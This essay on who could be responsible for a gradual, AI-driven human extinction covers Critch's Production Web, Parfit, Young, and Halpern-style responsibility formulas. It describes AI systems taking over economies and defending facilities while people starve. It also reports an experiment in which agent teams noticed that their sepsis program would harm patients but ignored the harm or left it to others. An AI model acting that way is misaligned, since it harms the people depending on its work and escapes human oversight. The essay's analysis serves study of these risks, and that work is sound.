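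Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who ruins the taxpayers has less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil money, and so are freer to ignore them. Culture also depends on people, because an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. These limits have never been strong enough to prevent slavery or genocide, but every regime still needed at least some people to survive and cooperate.

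AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others, but AI may come to do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would then lose business to faster rivals. Students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would give employers even less reason to hire them. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so wage statistics would look reassuring for a while.

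Repairing one area can also make another more fragile. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Citizens then have enough money, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them for revenue, soldiers or clerks. If it later cuts the payments, they cannot strike, because they have no jobs. They might ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, but a state that decides what people read is harder to criticise. Or they might demand more direct democracy, but that would let anyone who can manipulate public opinion manipulate the government too.

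Rich countries already look after many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners. But workers have reasons to defend pensions, because their parents rely on them and they expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, pensions would lose much of that backing. Still, this part of the argument shows only that people would lose a safeguard. Something else would have to go wrong before they starved, since a government could go on feeding its citizens out of decency, habit or respect for the law.

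### From powerless to hungry

Competition for scarce resources could make people absolutely poorer even as the economy grows. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's combined income only doubles. Their share of all income falls to about 2%, which is relative disempowerment, but they can buy twice as much as before of anything whose price has not changed. However, AI-run businesses also need land. If they bid up its price fiftyfold, people can afford only a twenty-fifth as much land as before, and the food grown on it also becomes more expensive, even though films and games might be nearly free.

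Kulveit and colleagues describe a second mechanism, in which businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on because serving other AI-run businesses pays better. Tractor parts and refrigerated lorries would first become expensive and then hard to find. This seems less of a threat than the price of land. Customers who together spend twice as much as today's whole population would still be worth serving, so somebody would probably make the lorries, but spending cannot add much to the supply of land.

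The third mechanism would stop people from doing anything about the first two. Markets might move too fast for people to take part, and the rules might become too complicated to follow without an AI adviser.

### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a process like this that ends in extinction. In the story, rival technology companies sell AI "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost their entire job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The human staff leave with very generous retirement packages.

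At first people do well, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. The low prices also protect it in court, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members start to wonder whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, then gradually run out.

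Critch tells the story twice more with the same ending, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks that automate instead of being left behind. In the third version, countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and governments find that they could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, she catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition has a similar effect in the Production Web, because whenever one company declines to automate, another does so and takes its customers.

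Critch offers two explanations of the extinction. The first is that many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part but none being primarily responsible. The second is that competitive pressure to produce more gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from existing. Critch considers these compatible, just as chemistry and biology are compatible accounts of the human body. The first explanation suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing the pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both remedies are arguably necessary.

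The two accounts seem compatible as explanations of what caused the extinction. But only the first could identify an author, because competitive pressure has no aims, and Critch deliberately avoids treating the process as an agent. A manager still signed the contract, although competitive pressure can explain why, as it explained why Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake.

More agents may also be responsible for the extinction in the Production Web than first appears. The companies' true objectives lie in large, opaque networks shaped by training. If the factories' AI systems understand that people are dying and defend their facilities anyway, then hundreds of systems are each responsible for part of the killing. The starving world is a harder case because its AI systems need not have any objective that their owners would reject.

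### Acts that make no difference

In both stories, a company can truthfully say that humanity would have died out whatever it did. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that this is not always a good excuse. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither made a difference, yet both acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

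Parfit's case of the harmless torturers extends the point to large numbers. McMahan (2021) restates it in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*. There are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the traditional arrangement, each torturer presses a button that gives one victim a thousand simultaneous electric shocks for eight hours. A single shock would be imperceptible, but a thousand together cause agony. In the new arrangement, each button gives one shock to every victim. Each victim still receives a thousand shocks and suffers exactly as before, but no torturer has made anybody's pain noticeably worse. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody has done anything wrong.

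Parfit suggested that it might be less controversial to appeal to what the torturers do together, but he doubted that adding to harm from other people is any worse than adding to harm from nature. McMahan shares this doubt. He thinks each torturer's act is so wrong because the torturer knowingly and intentionally adds to a very great harm, whatever the source of the rest. He contrasts the torturers with a thousand people who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand different victims, so that a million people suffer a slight annoyance. Each of these people inflicts as much pain in total as a harmless torturer does, but what they do is less wrong because none of them contributes to agony. If McMahan is right, firms can't clear themselves by pointing out that they never coordinated.

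But the comparison fits the starving world badly in other respects. The torturers know what their buttons do, whereas a woman who orders groceries from a cheaper AI-run shop doesn't know that she is helping to end farming. Her order also feeds her family, while pressing the button achieves nothing worthwhile. A company that keeps buying farmland after people have begun to starve is much closer to a torturer, though it too may only be trying to avoid bankruptcy.

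The harm is different too. Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that Parfit takes pain as the standard example of harm. Pain can increase by tiny amounts, but a person either gets enough food to survive or does not, so most orders from the AI-run shop may do no harm while a few make the difference between survival and death. Parfit answers that even a minute chance counts when the stakes are high enough. A nuclear engineer, for example, shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If an order had a one-in-eight-billion chance of deciding whether eight billion people lived or died, the expected toll would be one death. But in a robust process the chance may be far smaller, because another customer would place the order instead.

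It is also unclear who belongs to the group that does the harm. Parfit defines it as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. The word "smallest" keeps out irrelevant people. Without it, one could add the dancer Fred Astaire to any pair of murderers, since the victim would also have lived if the murderers and Astaire had all acted differently. The definition likewise excludes the subsistence farmers in the starving world from the group that killed everyone. But it doesn't settle who is in the group. If any 300 of 1,000 companies could have stopped the process by holding back, countless different groups of 300 would meet the definition. Parfit recognises this difficulty in an example where five people stand on a platform to save trapped miners, though four would be enough, and he still says that the five together save the miners.

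### Complicity and structural injustice

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on taking part. He considers the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved thousands of airmen, hardly any of whom individually made a difference to the firestorm. Kutz holds each of them accountable for the destruction because each meant to do his part in the raid that caused it.

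The haulage firm and the bank in the starving world share no plan, and the haulage firms are trying to put one another out of business. Kutz treats harms without a shared plan, such as environmental damage, as harder cases. His account applies better to smaller groups within the process. The staff of an industry association who spend years blocking limits on AI-owned farmland share a project, and so do officials who together replace a police force with machines that will not refuse orders. None of them could excuse themselves by saying that the association or the ministry would have managed without them.

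Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) discusses a case much more like the starving world. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She finds another but can't afford the deposit, so she and her children face homelessness. The people she deals with obey the law and mostly treat her decently. Young calls the result a structural injustice and argues that everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain the housing market shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is about the future and doesn't imply blame. People with more power or privilege, or a greater ability to organise, may have to do more.

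On Young's view, a large AI company or a finance ministry would have to do much more than someone buying groceries, which seems right. But a responsibility to reform the economy ends when there is no economy left to reform, so it can't be used to attribute the extinction to anyone. Martha Nussbaum raised a further problem in the foreword to Young's book. If people have a duty to help change a system and do nothing for years, at some point they have failed in that duty, and it is hard to see why they should still escape blame. Young's account would then imply blame after all, at least for people who knew what was happening.

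### After the warnings

Some people have been warned. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast in which Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, in addition to other risks from AI. Most of that probability, 40 percentage points, was for a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. A government adviser who had read this forecast could hardly call the outcome unforeseeable.

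However, an adviser could have read it and reasonably disbelieved it, since other researchers think such an outcome unlikely. Most people will never read it, and believing it isn't enough to know what to do. Kulveit and colleagues say that intervention is still possible, but that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and limiting what AI systems can own. Each of these measures gives up some wealth or efficiency, and a country that adopted them alone might lose power to countries that did not.

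Held blamed unorganised bystanders for inaction only where the right action was obvious to a reasonable person. It is not obvious how to restructure the world economy, but some first steps are much easier to identify. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the AI share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A government could start doing this without a treaty and at little cost to its industries. If governments were warned and didn't collect these figures, it would be hard to excuse them by saying that nobody could see what was happening.

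Parfit adds that someone who does the best thing possible, given what everyone else is doing, may still have acted wrongly if they could have persuaded a group to do something better together. The head of a haulage firm might have had no good alternative to automation and no influence over the rest of the industry, but the leaders of the largest economies and AI companies could at least have tried to negotiate. If they had taken the warnings seriously and never tried, the drift would also be a collective failure by those leaders, rather than by humanity as a whole.

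### When nobody checks the whole

In the Production Web, AI systems eventually do most of the managing. Even if each of them had good values, they might all fail to notice that people were dying or to raise the alarm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, report that agents with individual alignment training can still act in misaligned ways as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

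In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445. Either a single agent did all the work, or a project manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

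With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's capability nor its result on the other task predicted how much less safely it behaved in a team.

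Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would act alone fail to act in a group. They had an AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

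Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program and for one coder to become the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. A similar combination worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker in the news task, where diffusion consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The experiments also do not show how other companies' models would behave.

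These results apply fairly well within a single organisation. A ministry might divide its welfare payments among a hundred AI agents that each check their own forms correctly, without any of them checking whether claimants can still afford food. The results apply less well to a whole economy, because the agents in the experiment had a common task and a manager. Rival companies have neither, and nobody has the authority to appoint a safety lead for all of them. An agent that noticed the problem could also have tried to fix it without losing its place to a competitor, whereas a firm in the Production Web that held back would have lost its customers.

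The experiment also provides little evidence about blame. Srinivasan and colleagues distinguish the behaviour they measured from a formal idea of diffused responsibility, which concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented. An agent's silence may explain why nobody fixed the program without making anyone less responsible for it. If a hospital used a team like this and patients died, we would want to know why the people who set it up had not made anybody responsible for the whole.

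### Would people go quietly?

Another objection is that gradual scenarios leave out the resistance we would expect from starving people. Jedlička supports this objection with several historical examples. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people whom it has ruined.

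People could resist before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI change society enough to redirect its development. People who expect AI to disempower everyone might then prevent it from doing so. Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

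That matters for extinction because one region that kept its farms could keep the species going. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such a region might become weak compared with its neighbours. Perhaps it would, but if the neighbours then took its farmland by force, we would know who was responsible.

Resistance does not always succeed. The Luddite textile workers had little lasting effect, and the British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. But suppressing a revolt is a decision. If a government used AI-run police to break up protests by people who could no longer afford food, it could not later claim that nobody had chosen to let them starve. Its leaders might not have intended extinction, and the companies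 outbidding the farmers might not have wanted the crackdown, but somebody would have understood what was happening and used force to keep it going.

There might be no large revolt. People might be comfortable until it was too late, and Jedlička suggests that some may grow attached to AI companions and defend the systems that provide them. A more peaceful decline would better fit the description "nobody's deed", but it would be harder to explain why people put up with it once food was short.

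Deliberate acts also play a part in another gradual scenario. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risks, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In Kasirzadeh's story, set in 2035, deepfakes, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unstable markets have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

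The slow part of this story explains why the attack does so much damage, but somebody orchestrated the attack, and states or armed groups chose to fight the wars. The blackouts and the battles would be attributable to them, but probably not the collapse, which went far beyond what they were trying to achieve. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is so interconnected that a local crisis can become global, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. Interconnection makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it is less convincing as a route to extinction, because the people with the fewest connections to the global economy would have the best chance of surviving its failure.

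### Does the last step need a decision?

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious geoengineering. According to The Sociable (2025), they found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, although it could do enormous damage if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. In the geoengineering scenario, the AI would need extinction as its objective. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

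Simple arithmetic supports some of this scepticism. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and extinction would then require someone to track them down.

Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that killing everyone would be easy for an AI that had already gained control of the world. Such an AI could order part of the population to kill the rest, and if its first plan failed, it would have billions of years to try another. This answers doubts about whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could succeed. But because the argument assumes that the AI decides to kill people, it doesn't show that they would die out if the AI had no wish to kill them.

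Even without such a wish, extinction could become likely over time. If a powerless humanity had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out each century, its chance of dying out within 100,000 years would be about 63%. But the eventual cause might be an asteroid that the AIs running the economy could have deflected but didn't. Disempowerment would then have contributed only by leaving people unable to save themselves.

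RAND's three scenarios all concern methods of mass killing, whereas people in the starving world lose their food through trade. A company can outbid a farmer for land that is for sale, but trade cannot remove a herder who owns her pasture, eats what she produces and owes nobody money, because she can refuse any price. Someone would have to change the law, tax her until she must sell, or send machines to evict her. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the possibility that people would become too weak to preserve their property rights, but in that case somebody stronger would have taken those rights from them.

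Each eviction could still be a separate decision. A land registry, perhaps run by an AI system, might approve a million evictions over fifty years without ever considering whether any humans would be left. The registry would have decided on every eviction and might share the blame for every death it could foresee, but nobody would have planned the extinction.

Pollution is the one route to extinction that would need no evictions. People have exterminated other species without meaning to. Sailors who landed on Mauritius hunted the dodo, the rats and pigs that came with them ate its eggs, and within about a century it was extinct. Humans are much harder to exterminate than dodos, because they live almost everywhere and can change how they live. In the Production Web, however, industry uses up the drinking water and the oxygen, which even the herder on her own pasture needs. Instruments would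 record the oxygen's decline for years, while a person or a machine read them and kept the factories running.

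## Calculating shares of responsibility in the three scenarios

Each firm in the Production Web could say that the oxygen would have run out even without its contribution. Computer scientists have developed formulas that measure how much an excuse like this reduces responsibility. The formulas start from a causal model, a simplified description of what affects what, and give each contributor a responsibility score from 0 to 1.

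### Why the but-for test fails

Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains causal models using the example of a forest fire. The model has three variables: whether lightning struck, whether an arsonist dropped a match, and whether the forest burned. It also has a rule for when the forest burns. In a dry forest, either the lightning or the match is enough, but in a wet forest it takes both. To find out what would have happened without the arsonist, we set the match to "not dropped", leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the forest still burns.

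Suppose there was both lightning and a match. In the wet forest, each passes the but-for test, because there would have been no fire without it. In the dry forest, neither passes, because the other would have started the fire anyway. The test therefore implies that neither caused the fire, which can't be right. It fails in the same way whenever each of several causes would have been enough on its own.

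It also fails when a group is larger than it needs to be. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, yet the votes together elected the winner. They use a definition of cause, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, that lets us change some other facts before applying the test, as long as those changes don't overturn the result by themselves. If five of the voters had chosen the loser, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. Each of the eleven votes is therefore a cause.

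### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act. In the 11–0 election, *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters scores 1. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

These scores are not shares of a fixed total. The scores of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6, while those of the eleven voters in the unanimous one add up to less than 2. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

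Their degree of blame also takes account of what the agent believed before acting. It is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, which is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility in each situation the agent thought possible, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of having the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

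A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug can likewise have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0, if she had no idea it was dangerous. But a lawyer might argue that she should have known, because the side effect was in the medical literature. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame can be applied to either what she believed or what she should have believed, and somebody has to decide which to use.

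### Three invented examples

The models below are invented, and they are much simpler than the stories they represent.

In the misuse model, everyone dies if a user orders the killing and a developer has released a system that can carry it out. Both happen, and everyone would have lived if either had not, so the user and the developer each have a responsibility of 1. The user was certain that the plan would work, so the user's blame is also 1. The developer thought there was a 2% chance that its release would lead to this, so its blame is 0.02. If it should have concluded from its own tests that the chance was 40%, its blame relative to that belief would be 0.4.

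Now suppose a rival had released an equally capable system. The developer's release no longer passes the but-for test, but it would if the rival had not released its system, so the developer scores 1/2. With nine such rivals, the developer would score 1/10. The user still scores 1, because no system would have killed anyone without the user's order.

In the misalignment model, two labs each build a system that would kill everyone by itself, and both systems act at the same time. One lab's decision makes a difference only if the other lab changes its own, so *k* is 1 and each lab's responsibility is 1/2. If each lab thought there was a 10% chance that a shared flaw made both systems deadly, each lab's blame would be 0.05. A lab that thought its own system had a 10% chance of being deadly but was certain that its rival's was safe would have a blame of 0.1, which is twice as high.

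In the model of gradual disempowerment, 100 firms automate, and 60 would have been enough to cause extinction. A firm makes the difference only if exactly 59 others automate, so 40 of the other 99 would have to not automate. Its responsibility is therefore 1/41, or about 0.024. Any 41 firms could have prevented the extinction by not automating, because only 59 would then have automated. If each firm gave extinction a 5% chance, each firm's blame is about 0.0012, and the total for all 100 firms is about 0.12.

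| Invented model | Agent | Other changes needed | Responsibility | Chance the agent gave the outcome | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | User | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Misuse | Developer | 0 | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Misalignment | Each lab | 1 | 1/2 | 10% | 0.05 |
| Gradual disempowerment | Each firm | 40 | 1/41 | 5% | 0.0012 |

The firms' scores are low mainly because many more firms automated than extinction required. If exactly 60 had automated, each would have scored 1. If a 61st had joined them, every score would have dropped to 1/2. It would be strange if a firm could halve its guilt by persuading a competitor to join in, and Parfit's harmless torturers are no less cruel because there are many of them. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often takes a different view from theirs. Under one of its standard principles, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink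 because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

A firm's blame also depends on what it believed about the other firms. The figure of 0.0012 applies if each firm expected all the others to automate. If a firm instead expected exactly 59 others to automate, and still thought there was a 5% chance that this many automated firms would be deadly, its blame would be 0.05, which is 41 times as high.

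### What the numbers leave out

The formulas do not account for intent. The user who wants everyone dead and the developer who wants to sell software have the same degree of responsibility, and their degrees of blame differ only because they have different beliefs. A developer who was certain of the result but cared only about the money would have a degree of blame of 1, just like the user. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. They say that Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires looking at what else he could have done.

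The formulas also can't settle whether an AI system is an agent. The misalignment model includes only the labs' decisions, but we could add a variable for each system's decision to kill. Each system and each lab would then score 1/2, so including the systems does not reduce the labs' scores. But a score doesn't make something an agent, since the lightning and the arsonist in the dry forest each score 1/2. Whether the factory system is more like the arsonist or the lightning depends on whether it has aims of its own. Matthias's responsibility gap concerns a separate question, whether the system can deserve blame.

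The scores also depend on which model someone chooses, and Halpern says there isn't necessarily a right one. If a model of a man's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, it cannot show that smoking caused the cancer. Similarly, a model of the starving world that included only customers' purchases would assign the companies no responsibility.

Even the amount of detail in the model can change the result. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model records only who threw, each scores 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0. Suzy then scores 1 if we are allowed to imagine Billy's perfectly aimed rock missing, and 1/2 if we are not.

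The same thing can happen with the labs. Suppose the first lab's system kills everyone on Monday, and the second lab's would have done so on Friday. In the more detailed model, the second lab's responsibility drops from 1/2 to 0, although it was just as reckless as the first. Its blame, meaning its expected responsibility, may still be high because it did not know it would come second, so blame seems the better guide here to how badly it behaved.

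The basic formula also treats every contribution as equal. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a weak porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would have made it collapse. The formula gives each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions, which would change the scores to 0.9 and 0.1. A similar adjustment could give a bank that automates half a country's lending a larger share than a small haulage firm, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

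Halpern regards the dependence on a model as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. This is useful when they agree about the model's purpose. In a dispute over who destroyed humanity, they would probably disagree about which variables to include for the same reasons they disagree about whom to blame.

### How much blame a group deserves

How much the 100 firms deserve blame as a group should depend on what they could have done together, so the sum of their individual blame scores, 0.12, doesn't measure it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, discuss 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does the same, and the fish die out. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had earlier measured a person's blameworthiness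 by how much another action would have reduced the chance of the outcome, with a discount for the sacrifice that action would have required. Each fisherman scores close to 0 on this measure because he correctly believed that he could not save the fish alone, yet the group seems clearly to blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore compare what a group did with what it could have organised. The group's blameworthiness is

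*d* × (*N* − *c*)/*N*,

where *d* is how much organising would have reduced the probability of the outcome, *c* is the extra cost of organising, and *N* determines how heavily the cost counts. If the group had several options, we take the one that gives the highest score. Fishermen who share no language might find it almost impossible to coordinate, so their score would be close to 0. If they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, it would be high.

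Suppose the 100 firms believed there was a 5% chance of extinction if they carried on, and that an agreement to limit automation would reduce it to 1%. If the agreement's extra cost was a quarter of *N*, the group's blameworthiness would be 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03. If they should have known that the true figures were 90% and 10%, it would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Deciding whose beliefs to use is harder for a group than for one person. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's beliefs would be, and suggest using either one member's beliefs or what society thinks a reasonable person should believe.

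The formula doesn't require the group to be an agent, so it can be applied to firms that never set up a common procedure. It doesn't answer the objection to Held that only an agent can deserve blame, but someone who accepts that objection could still use the formula to find out how much the firms missed by failing to organise.

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's score is the average amount by which the group's blameworthiness rises when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. This is the only method that satisfies three conditions: the individual scores add up to the group's score, renaming the members changes nothing, and a member who contributes more to the blameworthiness of every possible group never gets a lower score. If the 100 firms are identical,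 each gets a hundredth of the total, or 0.0003 in the first case and 0.006 in the second.

Members who could have helped at lower cost get a larger share. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that all of them want, because five vote against it. Given one member's beliefs, the whole committee's score is about 0.39. Her score is about 0.07 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000, but about 0.12 if it would have cost only 500. Similarly, a rich company that could have afforded to slow down would deserve more of the blame than a firm close to bankruptcy.

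Not everyone thinks it makes sense to divide responsibility this way. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient contributes a particular fraction of it. If he is right, a group could be to blame for an extinction even though there is no correct way to divide that blame among its members.

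### Can a decision rule always leave someone responsible?

Perhaps institutions could be designed so that somebody is always responsible for what a group decides. Braham and van Hees (2018) call an outcome a void if nobody is responsible for some feature of it. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they show that preventing voids can fragment responsibility, so that people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, a hiring committee is split equally between Ben and Alice, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice's supporters are responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist but not for its going to a man, while Charlie's supporters are responsible for its going to a man but not for its going to a social choice theorist.

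Braham and van Hees prove that a rule that can never produce a void or fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome. The proof assumes at least three possible outcomes, as when a council must choose between keeping control of AI, handing over power and surviving, or taking a course that ends in extinction. Under any other rule, at least one possible combination of choices produces a void or fragmentation, though others may not. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because voids let guilty managers escape responsibility. That seems right for extinction too, since it would be better to argue about which official was responsible for which part of the disaster than to find that none was responsible for the deaths.

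Whether there is a void depends on what "could have done otherwise" means. Braham and van Hees require only that a person contributed to the outcome and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. If the 100 firms understood the danger, each meets this condition, because each belonged to some set of 60 that was just large enough to cause the outcome, and each could have stayed out of that set. A firm might reply that bankruptcy was not a reasonable alternative.

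*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter test. Someone is responsible only if, at some point, they had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what anyone else did. The user and the developer in the misuse model both meet this condition. If the two labs act simultaneously, neither meets it, because the other could still have killed everyone. None of the 100 firms meets it alone, although any 41 of them would as a group.

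For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, Naumov and Tao prove that a rule has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, it reaches a point where a single agent can guarantee either answer. The result does not hold if there is a third option. When people lack some of the relevant information, the rules without gaps fall strictly between two versions of elected dictatorship, which differ in how much the dictator has to know.

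Their example of nuclear missiles suggests that the result is less worrying for extinction than it sounds. The US president has to order a launch, and two officers have to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. The gap appears only if the missiles don't launch, since none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone. A rule that gave several governments a veto over a dangerous AI system would likewise leave a gap if they failed to release a useful system, but not if they released one that killed everyone.

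Vetoes make several people responsible at once, which can let each of them blame the others. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), by the same researchers, considers rules under which people act in turn and know what everyone before them has done. It proves that any such rule that never makes two people responsible for the same result is an elected dictatorship. With only two people, one of them must be a dictator from the start. The theorem doesn't cover a majority vote by paper ballot, because people vote without seeing one another's choices. With three or more voters, such a vote avoids shared responsibility, but only because no voter can guarantee the result alone, so nobody is individually responsible.

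These theorems count responsibility for good results as well as bad ones. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) considers only bad results and says that many rules then produce neither gaps nor shared responsibility. In one of its examples, a driver brakes at a yellow light with a heavy lorry close behind him. The lorry will hit him if he brakes, whatever its driver does, so he alone is responsible for the crash. Even if a rule always makes one person responsible, that person may therefore have been trying to obey the law. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking whether a rule can produce gaps or shared responsibility is very hard in general, even if each person acts only once and in a fixed order. No known efficient method works for every such rule.

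Even when nobody is responsible for a disaster, someone may be responsible for the fact that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov, in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this second-order responsibility. Suppose the first lab builds its deadly system, and the second lab, knowing this, builds one too. The first lab could not have guaranteed humanity's survival, and the second could no longer save anyone, so neither is responsible in the ordinary sense. But the first lab is second-order responsible because, if it had held back, the second could have prevented extinction and would have been responsible for causing it by building its system.

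One can repeat the step by asking who is responsible for the lack of anyone with second-order responsibility, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, in turn, and could together have avoided the bad result, at least one of them is responsible at order *n* or lower. If the 100 firms automate one after another, then under the definition each of the first 60 is responsible at the 41st order, and the last 40 are not responsible at any order because extinction was already certain when they acted. This assumes that every firm knew how many had automated before it and that 60 would be enough to cause extinction.

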